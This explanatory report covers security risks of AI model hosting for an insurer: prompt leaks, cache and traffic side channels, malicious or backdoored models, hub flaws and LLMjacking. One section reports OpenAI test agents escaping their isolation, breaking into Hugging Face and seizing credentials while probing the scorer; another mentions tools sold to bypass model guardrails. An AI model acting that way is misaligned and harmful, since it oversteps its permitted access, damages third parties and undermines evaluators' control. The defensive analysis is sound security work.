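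BOL News' *Chinese AI firm MiniMax faces data security concerns* reports that MiniMax's statement did not address the Feishu episode or the attempts to download private code mentioned in the test prompts. The team saw these attempts after the link-fetching apparently stopped on October 22, and doesn't know who made them or whether they succeeded.

Even by its own account, MiniMax stored part of the content of prompts that customers had marked for no storage, and that part can be the most sensitive. Many file-sharing links open for anyone who has them, so if the insurer's prompt included such a link to a customer's claim photographs, a company that kept only the link could still see them.

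### What planted secrets can't establish

Prompts may have been stolen even if nobody uses the keys planted in them, because a thief who copies prompts to sell the customer data, or to train a model, may never try the keys. Suppose the insurer sends 1,000 prompts with planted keys to a host and no key is ever used. If each prompt independently has the same chance p of being stolen and having its key used, the chance that no key is used is (1 − p)^1000. That falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.3%, so the insurer can be fairly confident that p is no higher than that. But if thieves try only a tenth of the keys they steal, as many as 3% of prompts could have been stolen.

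The calculation also assumes that theft is spread evenly over time. In the largest break-in, the thief took everything during a few short windows, so a customer who sent all 1,000 test prompts the week before would have detected no theft. An insurer that wants to use the method should keep sending a few planted secrets every hour. OpenRouter is adapting the method for its own continuous checks.

The meaning of a used secret depends on its type. A login with a stolen AWS key is almost certainly malicious, but a link may have been opened by a thief's system, a malware scanner or an agent carrying out a helpful task. Dragos also recorded large American providers returning to fetch links after a request, but a fetch alone doesn't show that anyone kept the prompt or that a person read it.

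An internet address is also weak evidence of identity. The team noticed unusual activity from the Moscow region involving links it had sent to MiniMax, but could not establish that anyone had opened them from Russia.

Dragos chose which services to test and how often, so the two million prompts don't give a breach rate for the industry. It has not published results for each service, so a customer of Bedrock or Foundry can't look up how their provider did.

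### Timing a shared cache

Planted secrets reveal a leak only when someone uses what leaked. Response times can reveal a weakness in a service before anyone exploits it.

A model processes a prompt by computing a large set of intermediate values for each token, which providers call the key-value cache. If a later prompt starts with the same text, the provider can reuse those values and begin its answer sooner. This saves money, since many prompts start with the same long instructions. But if the provider shares the cache among customers, one customer can infer from a fast answer that someone else recently sent the same opening.

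Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested whether providers shared a prompt cache between accounts. They sent a prompt from one account, sent the same prompt from another, and timed the second response. They repeated this many times and used a statistical test to check whether the times followed the same distribution as those for new prompts, as they should if the accounts did not share a cache.

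Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers and detected caching at 8. Seven of those, including OpenAI, shared the cache among all customers. The researchers told the providers before publishing, and at least five made changes, such as limiting each cache to one organisation.

An attacker can use a shared cache to confirm a guess but not to read an unknown prompt. The guess has to match the prompt from the first word, and the insurer's prompts begin with its private standing instructions. Someone who knew those instructions word for word could try different names after them to find out whose claims the assistant was handling. This would take many attempts, and each one puts the attacker's own guess in the cache. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) still includes leaks between customers through shared caches among the open security problems of these services.

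Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) described a flaw in some graphics processors that let one program read data another had left in a small area of fast memory. On an AMD card running a small model, each query leaked about 181 megabytes, enough to reconstruct the model's answer with high precision. The attacker had to run code on the same processor. Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination had fixed some of their devices by January 2024, while AMD was still working on a fix. Nvidia, whose chips dominate AI data centres, said its devices were not affected.

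### Guessing the topic from encrypted traffic

An eavesdropper on the network can't read an encrypted answer, but can see how much data arrives and when. Most chat services stream their answers, sending one or a few words at a time as soon as the model produces them. Encryption hides the words but barely changes their length, so the eavesdropper can see a pattern in the sizes of the pieces and the pauses between them.

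In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or showed that the sizes and timing of encrypted packets can reveal a conversation's topic. Using only this information, they trained classifiers to distinguish conversations about the legality of money laundering from unrelated ones, and tested them on traffic from 28 models from major providers. For many of the models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a standard measure where 100% means perfect separation of the two groups.

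As with guardrails, most of an accurate classifier's alarms can be false when its targets are rare, so McDonald and Bar Or also estimated results for one target conversation in 10,000. For many models, the classifier could be set to raise no false alarms and still find 5% to 20% of the target conversations. An internet provider or a government could use such a classifier to choose people for closer attention, though it would miss most target conversations.

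OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed answer, and Mistral did something similar. Microsoft judged that, after this change, the attack was no longer a practical risk to its own service. However, in the paper's tests, random padding, sending words in groups and injecting dummy packets each weakened the attack, but none stopped it completely.

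The insurer is less exposed than a person using a chatbot in a café, because its software contacts the model over the cloud's own network. But the answer still travels over the connection between the insurer's website and the customer. If the website waits for the whole answer and sends it at once, an eavesdropper can learn its total length but not the timing of its parts.

### Fewer companies on the route

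Most of the leaks that Moore found happened between the customer and the model, so the simplest remedy is to use fewer intermediaries. Moore says that a privacy flag binds only the first company to receive the request. Dragos recommends buying directly from a large provider, and rates this as the smallest exposure short of running the model oneself. An insurer that calls a model on Bedrock from its own AWS account already does this. The insurer still depends on one company's security and honesty, and large American providers' systems also do things with prompts that customers may not expect, such as fetching links.

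A company that needs a gateway can at least limit which hosts receive its prompts. OpenRouter lets customers restrict requests to ZDR endpoints and exclude hosts that may store data, but it allows such hosts by default. Opting out of training in the account settings excludes only hosts that train on prompts, not those that keep them for other reasons. Customers can also list the hosts they accept, then use planted secrets to check that the settings change where requests go.

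The insurer should also send less data. Software can remove keys and passwords in common formats from prompts, but the customer's payments must remain so that the assistant can find the double charge.

### Running the model in-house

If the insurer runs an open model on its own computers, no outside company receives the prompts. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list, Nvidia's DGX Spark, costs $6,950, but Dragos thinks that for most teams self-hosting makes sense only for the most sensitive work. The insurer would also need staff to maintain the machine and would have to give up models that their makers don't offer for download, including GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

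The insurer would also take over the provider's security work, which many companies do badly. The Hacker News' *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (2026) describes a scan by the security company Intruder, which found many self-hosted systems open to anyone on the internet, usually because the software doesn't require a login unless the administrator turns one on. Some exposed users' complete conversations. Paganini's *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (2026) reports a separate study by Mysterium VPN, in which only 2% of 36,769 exposed AI endpoints had a login check at the web-server level. Some of the others may check users in another way, and neither scan covered systems that their owners had properly hidden. But a prompt on an open server in the insurer's own office is less private than one on Bedrock.

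### Keeping prompts encrypted in memory

Confidential computing is meant to let a company rent a machine without trusting its owner. The processor encrypts memory, so an administrator sees only scrambled data. It also signs a statement of which software it is running, a step called attestation. The customer's software sends the prompt only if the signature is genuine and the statement lists the expected software. *AI vendors can't be trusted to secure their systems*, a commentary on how newsrooms should protect their sources, treats zero-data-retention (ZDR) contracts as a minimum and recommends confidential computing and, ultimately, local models.

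Confidential computing slows models fairly little. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 processor, engineers at Phala measured a slowdown of less than 7% on typical language-model queries and almost none with large models. Most of the slowdown came from encrypting data as it moved between the main processor and the graphics processor. Phala sells confidential computing, so it had an interest in a low figure. Customers who use confidential computing also have fewer models and machines to choose from, and somebody has to check the attestations, because otherwise customers are still relying on the host's word.

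Some known attacks on confidential computing need only software. CacheWarp, published in 2023, let a malicious host interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD server processors, and AMD released an update for the third generation of those chips. Other attacks require physical access. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published TEE.fail, which uses a device costing less than $1,000 to record the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. On Intel machines, they extracted the secret keys that sign attestations. On AMD machines, they recovered signing keys from software running inside a protected virtual machine, but not AMD's own attestation key, which a separate secure processor holds. A dishonest host with an Intel attestation key can falsely attest that a prompt is going to a protected machine. The researchers also showed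 that the attack undermines the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind outside the scope of their products' protections.

A large cloud company guards its buildings and has a lot to lose, so this attack adds little to the risk there. It matters more with a small, unfamiliar host, where customers have the most reason to want protection from the machine's owner. Encrypted memory also doesn't stop approved software from leaking prompts. The program that handles prompts works with them unencrypted, so an attacker who breaks into it can read them. If that program forwards requests to another company, as Novita's did by mistake, the prompt will leave the machine even though the attestation is accurate.

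## Studies of third-party model catalogues

An insurer can run an open model itself so that no outside company sees its prompts, but it still has to get the model from somewhere. It often uses Hugging Face, the dominant hub for sharing models, which hosts more than two million.

### From an upload to a cloud account

Anyone can open an account on Hugging Face and upload a model, which is a folder containing weights (the numbers learned in training), settings and sometimes code. Developers refer to a model by its author and name, as in "AIOrg/Translator_v1".

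Google and Microsoft list many of these models in their own catalogues. An engineer at the insurer who wants a small model to sort incoming letters could pick one from Google's Model Garden without ever visiting Hugging Face. Google's platform fetches the files from Hugging Face, starts a machine and loads the model on it. Any code in the files then runs with the permissions of that machine's identity.

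According to *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a green check mark beside a model in Google's catalogue means that Google has verified that the model can be deployed there. The mark mainly indicates that the model will run. Hugging Face scans uploads with its own tools and displays warnings from outside security companies. But earlier research by Di Gregorio and colleagues, cited in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026), found that such safeguards often gave only partial protection and left responsibility with users. The insurer should assume that it must check the files itself unless its contract says otherwise.

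### Files that run code when loaded

Many models are distributed in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and some of these instructions call a named function with given arguments. Python needs these calls to rebuild complicated objects, but it doesn't check whether the function is related to the model. A malicious file can therefore start a program as soon as someone loads the model. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, relies on pickle. Unit 42 found a pickle file even in Vertex AI's own agent deployment.

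Safer formats such as SafeTensors and GGUF store weights without instructions for calling functions. TensorFlow's SavedModel format falls between these and pickle in safety. It stores a graph of operations, and an attacker can misuse some ordinary ones to read files or open a command line.

Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, searched new uploads to Hugging Face and two other hubs for malicious models. Most scanners search a file for the names of dangerous functions. Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, instead loads each model on an isolated machine, gives it made-up input and records its system calls. It then compares these calls with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour, such as reading a password file and sending the contents to an outside address.

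| Scan | Models scanned | Flagged | Malicious on inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelShield, uploads from March 25 to May 5, 2026 | 145,000 | Not given | 41, including 2 samples of real-world malware |
| Four ordinary scanners, on part of the same collection | 10,000 | 565 | 8 |
| ModelShield, continued until August 19, 2026 | 224,164 | Not given | 105 more, including 2 samples of real-world malware |

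The first scan covered 145,000 models, 105,000 of them from Hugging Face. All 41 malicious models were on Hugging Face, about one in every 2,600 scanned there. Ali and Case classify only two of the 41 as real-world malware. Some of the others may be tests by security researchers, who also upload such files.

ModelShield found five of the eight malicious models in the 10,000-model subset. Of the three it missed, two crashed before their hidden code ran, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing further. If ModelShield missed the same share in the first scan, where it found 41 malicious models, the actual total would be about 66, though eight models are too few for a firm estimate.

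Only 1.4% of the models that the ordinary scanners flagged were malicious, so an analyst would have to inspect about 70 flagged models to find a malicious one. Of the 41 models that ModelShield had caught, ModelAudit detected 38, Fickling 33, PickleScan (which Hugging Face uses) 23 and ModelScan 12. This comparison favours ModelShield, since it includes only models that ModelShield found. On an independent set of 84 malicious files, ModelShield caught 47, while ModelScan, PickleScan and ModelAudit each caught at least 75. Most of the files that ModelShield missed did nothing harmful when run; some only printed a message. ModelShield raised no false alarms on 252 harmless files, while ModelScan and PickleScan each raised 16 and ModelAudit raised 91.

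One of the two pieces of real-world malware was disguised as a version of Qwen2, a well-known language model. Its weights should have taken up about 300 megabytes, but the file was 10.2 kilobytes. Loading it gave an attacker a command line on the victim's machine. It was downloaded 108 times in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners detected it. The other collected details about the victim's machine and sent them to outside servers. These details included environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and keys.

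Of the 41 models, 19 did nothing harmful until someone used them, so loading one without seeing anything unusual would not have shown that it was safe.

Nguyen and colleagues searched public GitHub code for 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged. They found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in more than 5,000 projects. One flagged model, a sentiment classifier, had over 655,000 downloads. These figures don't measure how many projects contain malware, because a flag may only mean that a file uses a risky format. It is more worrying that the code patterns they extracted showed no sign that developers had checked where a model came from. Many developers had switched off protections or relied on permissive default settings.

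### Names that change hands

A model's name can also end up referring to a different model. When an author deletes a Hugging Face account, its name becomes available again. Someone else can register that name, upload a model under the old model's name and wait for other people's software to fetch it.

Customers are less likely to notice that a stranger has taken over a company's old account name if the company had first moved its models to a new account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so customers' software keeps working. If the company then deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the stranger's model takes priority over the redirect, and customers receive the stranger's files without any change to their own code.

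Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42 searched Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues for models that were still offered although the author's account no longer existed, and found several in each. They registered one abandoned account name from each catalogue and uploaded models containing code that would connect back to them. When they deployed the models through the catalogues, the code ran.

On Google's platform, the researchers gained access to a container with limited reach. On Microsoft's, they obtained the permissions of the machine serving the model, which gave them a foothold in the customer's Azure environment. They then removed the hostile code. They do not report any attacker having used the method.

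They also found abandoned names in thousands of open-source projects and in several models on Kaggle, Google's site for data scientists. They don't publish exact numbers of models checked or vulnerable, so their work doesn't give a rate like Ali and Case's. Their findings do show that a listing in a large company's catalogue did not guarantee who had written the files.

Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist, and blocks their deployment. The scan might still miss an account name that someone re-registers within hours of its release, because the account would exist again by the next scan. Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September 2025 that the underlying problem remained for anyone who fetches models by name alone.

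### Models that wait for a trigger

Even if the insurer's letter-sorting model has a harmless file format and comes from its real author, it may still have a backdoor. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger. For example, someone could train the model to mark any letter containing a specific odd phrase as "approved for payment".

Some backdoors change a model's architecture, the sequence of calculations it performs. A scanner can look for unexpected calculations, and Protect AI's database has a category for these changes. A backdoor can also exist only in the weights. The file then contains the same kinds of numbers in the same arrangement as a clean one, with no function name for a scanner to find. ModelShield wouldn't detect this kind of backdoor either, because printing "approved for payment" requires no unusual request to the operating system.

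Testing is unlikely to find the trigger by chance. If a phrase occurs in one ordinary letter in a million, the chance that it appears in none of 10,000 test letters is

(1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 99%.

The attacker knows the phrase and can put it in every letter.

The scans above measure suspicious files and harmful system activity, not backdoors in model weights, so a low count of malicious files doesn't show that such backdoors are rare.

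Backdoors that run code can also stay inactive until something triggers them. Ali and Case acknowledge that ModelShield may miss code that runs only on a specific input, in a particular environment or after a delay. They use made-up images and sentences only to make the model run, and an attacker can choose a trigger that these inputs are unlikely to contain.

### Applications hosted at the hubs

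Hubs also host applications, called Spaces on Hugging Face, that let people try a model in a browser without deploying it. A claims handler might paste a customer's letter into one for a quick translation, sending it to a stranger's application.

Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, examined 972,546 public applications on three hubs: 938,602 on Hugging Face, 25,340 on Replicate and 8,604 on Alibaba's ModelScope. They found that all three hubs isolated different applications from one another. However, requests from different users of the same application could share a container, and none of the hubs automatically deleted one user's temporary files before the next user arrived.

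The access controls failed in several ways:

- **Readable logs.** Hugging Face hid the button for viewing a public application's logs from everyone but its developer, but any user could still obtain the logs through the programming interface. Replicate's logs were also open, but a reader needed a random 26-character identifier. ModelScope restricted logs to administrators.
- **Tokens that outlived their owners.** On Hugging Face, an access token stayed valid for 24 hours even if its owner deleted the application and the account. If a company then registered the same names, the previous owner's token could open the company's private application.
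- **Passwords in published code.** In 65 applications on Hugging Face and Replicate, developers had written the password into code that anyone could download. One belonged to a university's system for advising students, where the password opened a panel with students' private data.
- **Excessive browser permissions.** Hugging Face passed up to 27 permissions to each embedded application. If a user allowed one application to use the camera, a malicious one opened later could use it without asking.

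The open logs matter because applications write so much to them. Gu and colleagues' software identified 9,372 applications that logged what users typed, including 62 that logged medical details. It also looked for developers' passwords and keys in logs, and for places where a user's input could run as a command. The researchers checked samples of both kinds of finding by hand.

| Problem | Flagged | Sample checked | Confirmed | Estimated total |
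|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords or keys written to logs | 936 applications | 500 | 94 | About 180 |
| User input that can run as a command | 1,442 places in code | 300 | 83 | About 400 |

The estimates apply the sample's confirmation rate to everything the software flagged. They leave out cases it missed, and a manual check of 100 unflagged high-risk applications found five such cases. Many more applications, 139,475, used versions of Gradio (a toolkit for building web pages around models) with known flaws that could let an attacker run code. Gu and colleagues counted these by version number and did not test whether each was exploitable.

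The researchers also found 27 applications with backdoors, which were ordinary malicious code rather than triggers in model weights. Some had been online for more than a year. At least one backdoor had spread when another user copied the application, which takes one click on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face fixed several of the reported problems and paid the researchers $2,369. The platforms had removed eight of the 27 backdoored applications by publication, but problems such as the readable logs remained unfixed. Until a hub confirms a fix, the insurer's staff should assume that others can read anything they type into a public application.

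### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure the models' full ability and had tried to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. The agents got around both restrictions through a shared server that supplied software packages.

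METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the server as a message board and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse more than 70,000 messages and files, so the details are less certain than the overall course of events.

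OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on July 10 an agent collected 14 Hugging Face credentials that their owners had left exposed on the internet. All 14 allowed changes to files. The next day, agents used previously unknown flaws in the way Hugging Face processed datasets to read passwords from its servers and then run commands on those servers. By July 12 they had administrator-level access to several clusters of machines and had taken database, cloud and code-repository credentials in four regions.

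The companies and the investigators disagree about the agents' motive. OpenAI (2026) said on July 21 that the agents wanted the test's solutions. Five weeks later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents had already worked out the secret strings but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. The scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

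Hugging Face reported finding no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and said its software packages were clean (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). According to an account in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently related to the test. Some agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Hugging Face closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and advised users to replace their access tokens.

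The incident is therefore evidence that an intruder can get deep into the hub, but not that altered models reached customers. The possible consequences are still serious, because the Google, Microsoft and Kaggle catalogues all take models from Hugging Face. An intruder who replaced a popular model there might reach customers of all three, and anyone who downloads it directly. Using two clouds would give the insurer little extra protection if both fetched the same files from the hub.

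The 14 exposed credentials suggest an easier attack, in which someone with permission to change an account's files uploads new versions of its models without breaking into the hub. Gu and colleagues found 125 cases of Hugging Face keys left in applications' code or images, though they don't say how many of the keys allowed file changes.

The attackers got in by a route that was also familiar. They put code in a dataset, and the hub's software ran it. Datasets are generally regarded as mere data, as model files once were.

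Hugging Face's investigators wanted a model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial hosted services they tried first blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. They ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own machines instead. An insurer that expects to investigate incidents with a rented model should find out beforehand whether the model's guardrails will allow this.

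### How well the remedies work

Safe formats come closest to solving a whole problem, because pickle attacks in the weights no longer work if the insurer accepts only SafeTensors files. The rest of the folder must still be checked, since it may contain code or settings that cause code to run. Converting an old pickle model also requires a trustworthy converter, and Hugging Face's official conversion application once had a flaw that let attackers impersonate it.

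If the insurer has to use pickle files, it can restrict which functions they may call. PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, works out which functions a library needs and blocks the rest. In Ali and Case's comparison, it stopped all 84 malicious files but also rejected 51 of the 252 harmless ones. Those false rejections would be a nuisance for a hub, but an insurer that uses three models can probably find replacements.

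Pinning means requesting a model by its exact version as well as its name. Hugging Face identifies each version by a long code derived from its contents. If a stranger takes over the name and uploads different files, a pinned request should fail instead of fetching them, because the pinned version isn't among them. Pinning also protects against a new version uploaded with a stolen credential. It doesn't help if the pinned version was malicious from the start, and it only works where the customer can choose the version. When an engineer clicks "deploy" in a catalogue, the catalogue may set the version instead.

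Saraf and Balassiano recommend that companies with sensitive systems copy a third-party model to their own storage after checking it. The companies can then keep using the model if its author deletes it or someone breaks into the hub that hosts it.

Signing would let a customer check who published a file. The maker computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a private key, and the customer's software checks the signature with the matching public key. An intruder at the hub could replace the file but could not produce a valid signature without the maker's private key. The customer has to get the public key from somewhere other than the hub's page, since anyone who takes over the maker's name there can post a new key. A valid signature is not evidence of quality, and the person who uploaded the false Qwen2 model could have signed it.

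Scanning is more practical for the insurer than the results for hubs suggest, because the insurer deploys only a few models and can investigate every warning. A hub that has to inspect 70 flagged models to find one malicious one needs a large staff. ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, and the insurer could run it alongside a scanner that reads files, since each catches malicious models that the other misses.

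Running the model without network access limits the damage when other checks fail. Of the 41 malicious models, 14 opened outside connections or gave someone remote control, which blocking the machine's outbound traffic would have prevented. The machine should also have no cloud role with access to anything valuable and no way to resolve external domain names, because DNS queries can carry data out. Malicious code could still delete files or tamper with the model's answers.

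None of these measures removes a trigger from the weights. Pinning and signing leave the backdoor unchanged, and network rules don't affect an answer that the insurer's own software collects and acts on. The insurer can choose model makers with a reputation to lose, but it is best protected by limiting what any answer can cause. If a letter marked "approved for payment" must still pass the refund cap and the check on the destination account, the attacker can't use the trigger phrase to send themselves the money.

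## Incident reports: stolen access to hosted models

An insurer that rents hosted models pays for everything they read and write, no matter who sends the request. Someone who steals its cloud credentials can therefore run the models, or sell access to them, at the insurer's expense. The security company Sysdig named this LLMjacking in May 2024, after "large language model" (LLM).

Most of what is known about LLMjacking, the theft of access to hosted models, comes from companies that investigated real break-ins, so the attacks certainly happen. The thief doesn't need to mislead a model, escape from a sandbox or open a claim.

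### From a stolen key to a resold answer

Many programs identify themselves to a cloud service with an access key, a long string that works until someone cancels it. A developer at the insurer might leave one in a public code repository. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* describes a group that collected such keys from public code on GitHub. More often, attackers started with another stolen cloud credential, such as a token from a session where someone had already logged in. A group that Google tracks as UNC6993 used a fake sign-up page for a community of AI users to trick visitors into pasting in a live token. Because the login was already complete, the thieves didn't need a password or a second login step.

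The thief then has to find out whether the key can be used to run models, without alerting its owner. In the first case Sysdig described, attackers had stolen credentials from a website with an old software flaw, and their software tested credentials on ten AI services. On Amazon Bedrock, it sent a request that was bound to fail, because the type of error would show whether the key had access to a model. No model ran, so the check cost almost nothing. The software also checked whether the account logged prompts.

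If the key has too few permissions, the thief searches code and databases for one with more, or creates new accounts. One intruder disguised a new account as a tool for reducing bills.

Next, the thief turns on expensive models. At first, attackers used models that the victim had already enabled, but during 2024 they began enabling models themselves, according to CyberInsider. In several of the 2026 incidents, intruders switched on AI services that the victim had switched off, so even a company that has never used Bedrock can receive a large bill for it.

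To resell the access, the thief sets up a reverse proxy, a server that accepts customers' requests and forwards each one with a stolen key. The customers never see the keys. When a victim cancels a key, the proxy can use another.

Sysdig estimated in 2024 that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day. It assumed that the attacker used the full quota of 500,000 tokens a minute in four regions, at an average of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens:

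500 × $0.016 × 1,440 minutes × 4 regions = $46,080.

Sysdig's estimate was a worst case for a model that is now obsolete, and nobody had received such a bill. Later that year, Sysdig raised it to over $100,000 a day for a more expensive model. By 2026, actual bills had reached that level.

### Mandiant's cases in 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking*, published on November 2, 2026, draws on incidents handled by Mandiant, Google's breach-investigation business. The attacks affected financial services, retail, technology and transportation organisations in North America, South America and Asia Pacific. Infosecurity Magazine reports that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the attackers.

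One attacker supplied stolen keys to Jet Night, a resale service. The attacker made more than 500,000 calls to models in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. That works out at roughly

500,000 calls ÷ 28,800 seconds ≈ 17 calls a second, and

$1,000,000 ÷ 500,000 calls = $2 a call.

Seventeen calls a second would not be unusual for a company with a busy chat service, but two dollars is a lot for one call. At the 2024 price in Sysdig's estimate, two dollars would buy 125,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. Prices have changed since then, but many of the calls were probably very long, as coding agents' calls tend to be.

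At this rate, the victim's bill grew by about $2,100 a minute and would have passed $100,000 after 48 minutes. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* gives the rate as "six digits in six minutes", about eight times as fast as in this case.

Jet Night sells unlimited use for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google's researchers believe the service can make a profit only with stolen keys. Bringing in $1 million would take more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions, so the thieves probably earned a small fraction of what the victim lost.

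Services like Jet Night, which Google calls "LLM mixers", pool stolen access from many victims, measure each customer's use and hide where requests come from. Separate groups often carry out the break-ins. Some sellers offer discounts of up to 97% and promise a free replacement if the AI company blocks an account, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report. Jet Night has told its customers about several outages, which probably happened because victims found the break-ins and cancelled their keys.

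Demand seems to be growing faster than supply. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約*, a Japanese account of an earlier Google report, says that buyers and sellers of AI accounts multiplied on criminal forums in 2026 and the average price more than doubled.

One attacker repeatedly created and deleted accounts to get around rate limits. The attacker also checked the victim's billing page to track the charges.

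Attackers who run up a victim's AI bill sometimes go through its data as well. In one intrusion, the attacker searched a data warehouse for administrator passwords and sensitive columns. ITmedia describes another in which an attacker used an exposed GitHub token to enter a company's Google Cloud account, turned on Gemini Enterprise and ran a retrieval system on the company's own data. If the insurer receives an unexpected AI bill, it should also check whether anyone has read its claims data.

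### Two minutes of requests, eight minutes to administrator

CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes an attack in May 2026 that began with a long-lived access key. CrowdStrike, a security company, doesn't name the cloud service, but the commands it lists are Bedrock commands. The attacker tried to run a model and received errors, one because no one had submitted a required form about the account's intended use.

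The attacker then created temporary credentials and attached an administrator policy to them. The policy gave them no permissions beyond those of the stolen identity, but the new credentials probably let the attacker log in to the web console and submit the missing form. The attacker had given the session a name that made it look like an ordinary login.

In the first two minutes after that, the attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests, or about 1,700 a second. The service's rate limits then blocked almost everything. The requests varied widely in length, model and region, as requests from many paying customers would. Some were tiny requests to one large model in one region, apparently to check that the service was still working.

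The attack was about 100 times as fast as the Jet Night one, but it may not have cost more. Many requests produced errors, and CrowdStrike gives no final bill, as Shivam notes in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*.

*AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an attack that Sysdig observed on November 28, 2025. The attacker found working AWS keys in public storage buckets that also held documents for a retrieval store. The keys belonged to an account that had broad read access and could change Lambda function code, but had only limited rights on Bedrock.

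One of those functions ran under a role with administrator rights. The attacker replaced the function's code so that it created a new key for an administrator, then read the key from the function's output. The new code ran successfully eight minutes after the attacker stole the first keys. XM Cyber's list of attack paths through Bedrock includes UpdateFunctionCode, the permission the attacker used to replace the code.

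The attacker went on to use 19 identities. After confirming that prompt logging was off, they ran nine models, including versions of Claude, Llama and DeepSeek, and accepted marketplace agreements for the models that required them. They also started a GPU machine that cost $32.77 an hour and shut it down after five minutes. They had prepared a web page that would issue fresh Bedrock credentials to any visitor, but lost access before putting it online.

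Brucato and Clark think the attacker used AI. The scripts had unusually thorough comments and error handling, and one tried to download code from an Anthropic repository that doesn't exist. The attacker also tried account numbers made of consecutive digits. Invented names and numbers like these are typical of language models. The speed of the attack is weaker evidence, because a person with prewritten scripts could also have been fast.

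### Microsoft's case against a resale network

Attackers can also use stolen access to generate illegal content under a customer's name. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia federal court over the abuse of AI services, including its Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft named four of the defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (February 2025).

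Microsoft alleges that the network, which it calls Storm-2139, collected customers' credentials from public sources. Some members wrote tools to bypass the models' guardrails, others adapted and sold the tools, and the buyers made sexual images, many of celebrities. An investigation of such images would lead first to the customer whose credentials the buyers had used. That customer might also lose service if the provider suspended the account.

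The court let Microsoft seize a website the network relied on. Members then began to blame each other, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to accuse former colleagues. The sender of one email claimed that a single proxy had more than 3,500 users, but had an interest in getting others into trouble. The lawsuit disrupted this network, but Google's 2026 cases suggest that it did little to discourage the rest of the trade.

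### Gateways hold many keys at once

If the insurer's gateway holds keys to Bedrock, OpenAI and Anthropic, a thief who breaks into it can run up bills with all three. Rate limits then help less, because each service counts only its own requests. In TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway*, the security company Check Point said the keys provide "direct, billable access to AI providers with no further authentication required".

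The gateway in question, LiteLLM, supports about 140 AI providers. Researchers have found several flaws in it.

| Flaw | What the attacker needed | What the attacker could do | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42271 | Any valid key to the gateway | Run commands on its machine | Version 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-35029, severity 8.7 | An account with few rights | Use administrator functions | Version 1.83.9 |
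| CVE-2026-59823, severity 5.3 | An account on the gateway | Make it send its AI providers' keys to another server | Version 1.83.9 |

Researchers at Horizon3.ai showed that an attacker could exploit CVE-2026-42271 without the key required in the first row by combining it with a flaw in Starlette, a web framework that LiteLLM uses. Starlette 1.0.1 fixes that flaw. On June 8, 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were using CVE-2026-42271 but gave no details of the attacks, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026). In one incident in Google's report, an attacker used another LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-40217, to turn ordinary keys into administrator credentials.

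*When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026), a Microsoft report from August, examines attacks on exposed AI systems, including LiteLLM gateways. The attackers collected credentials, set up lasting access and mined cryptocurrency. Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptocurrency mining because it makes money faster, but an intruder can do both.

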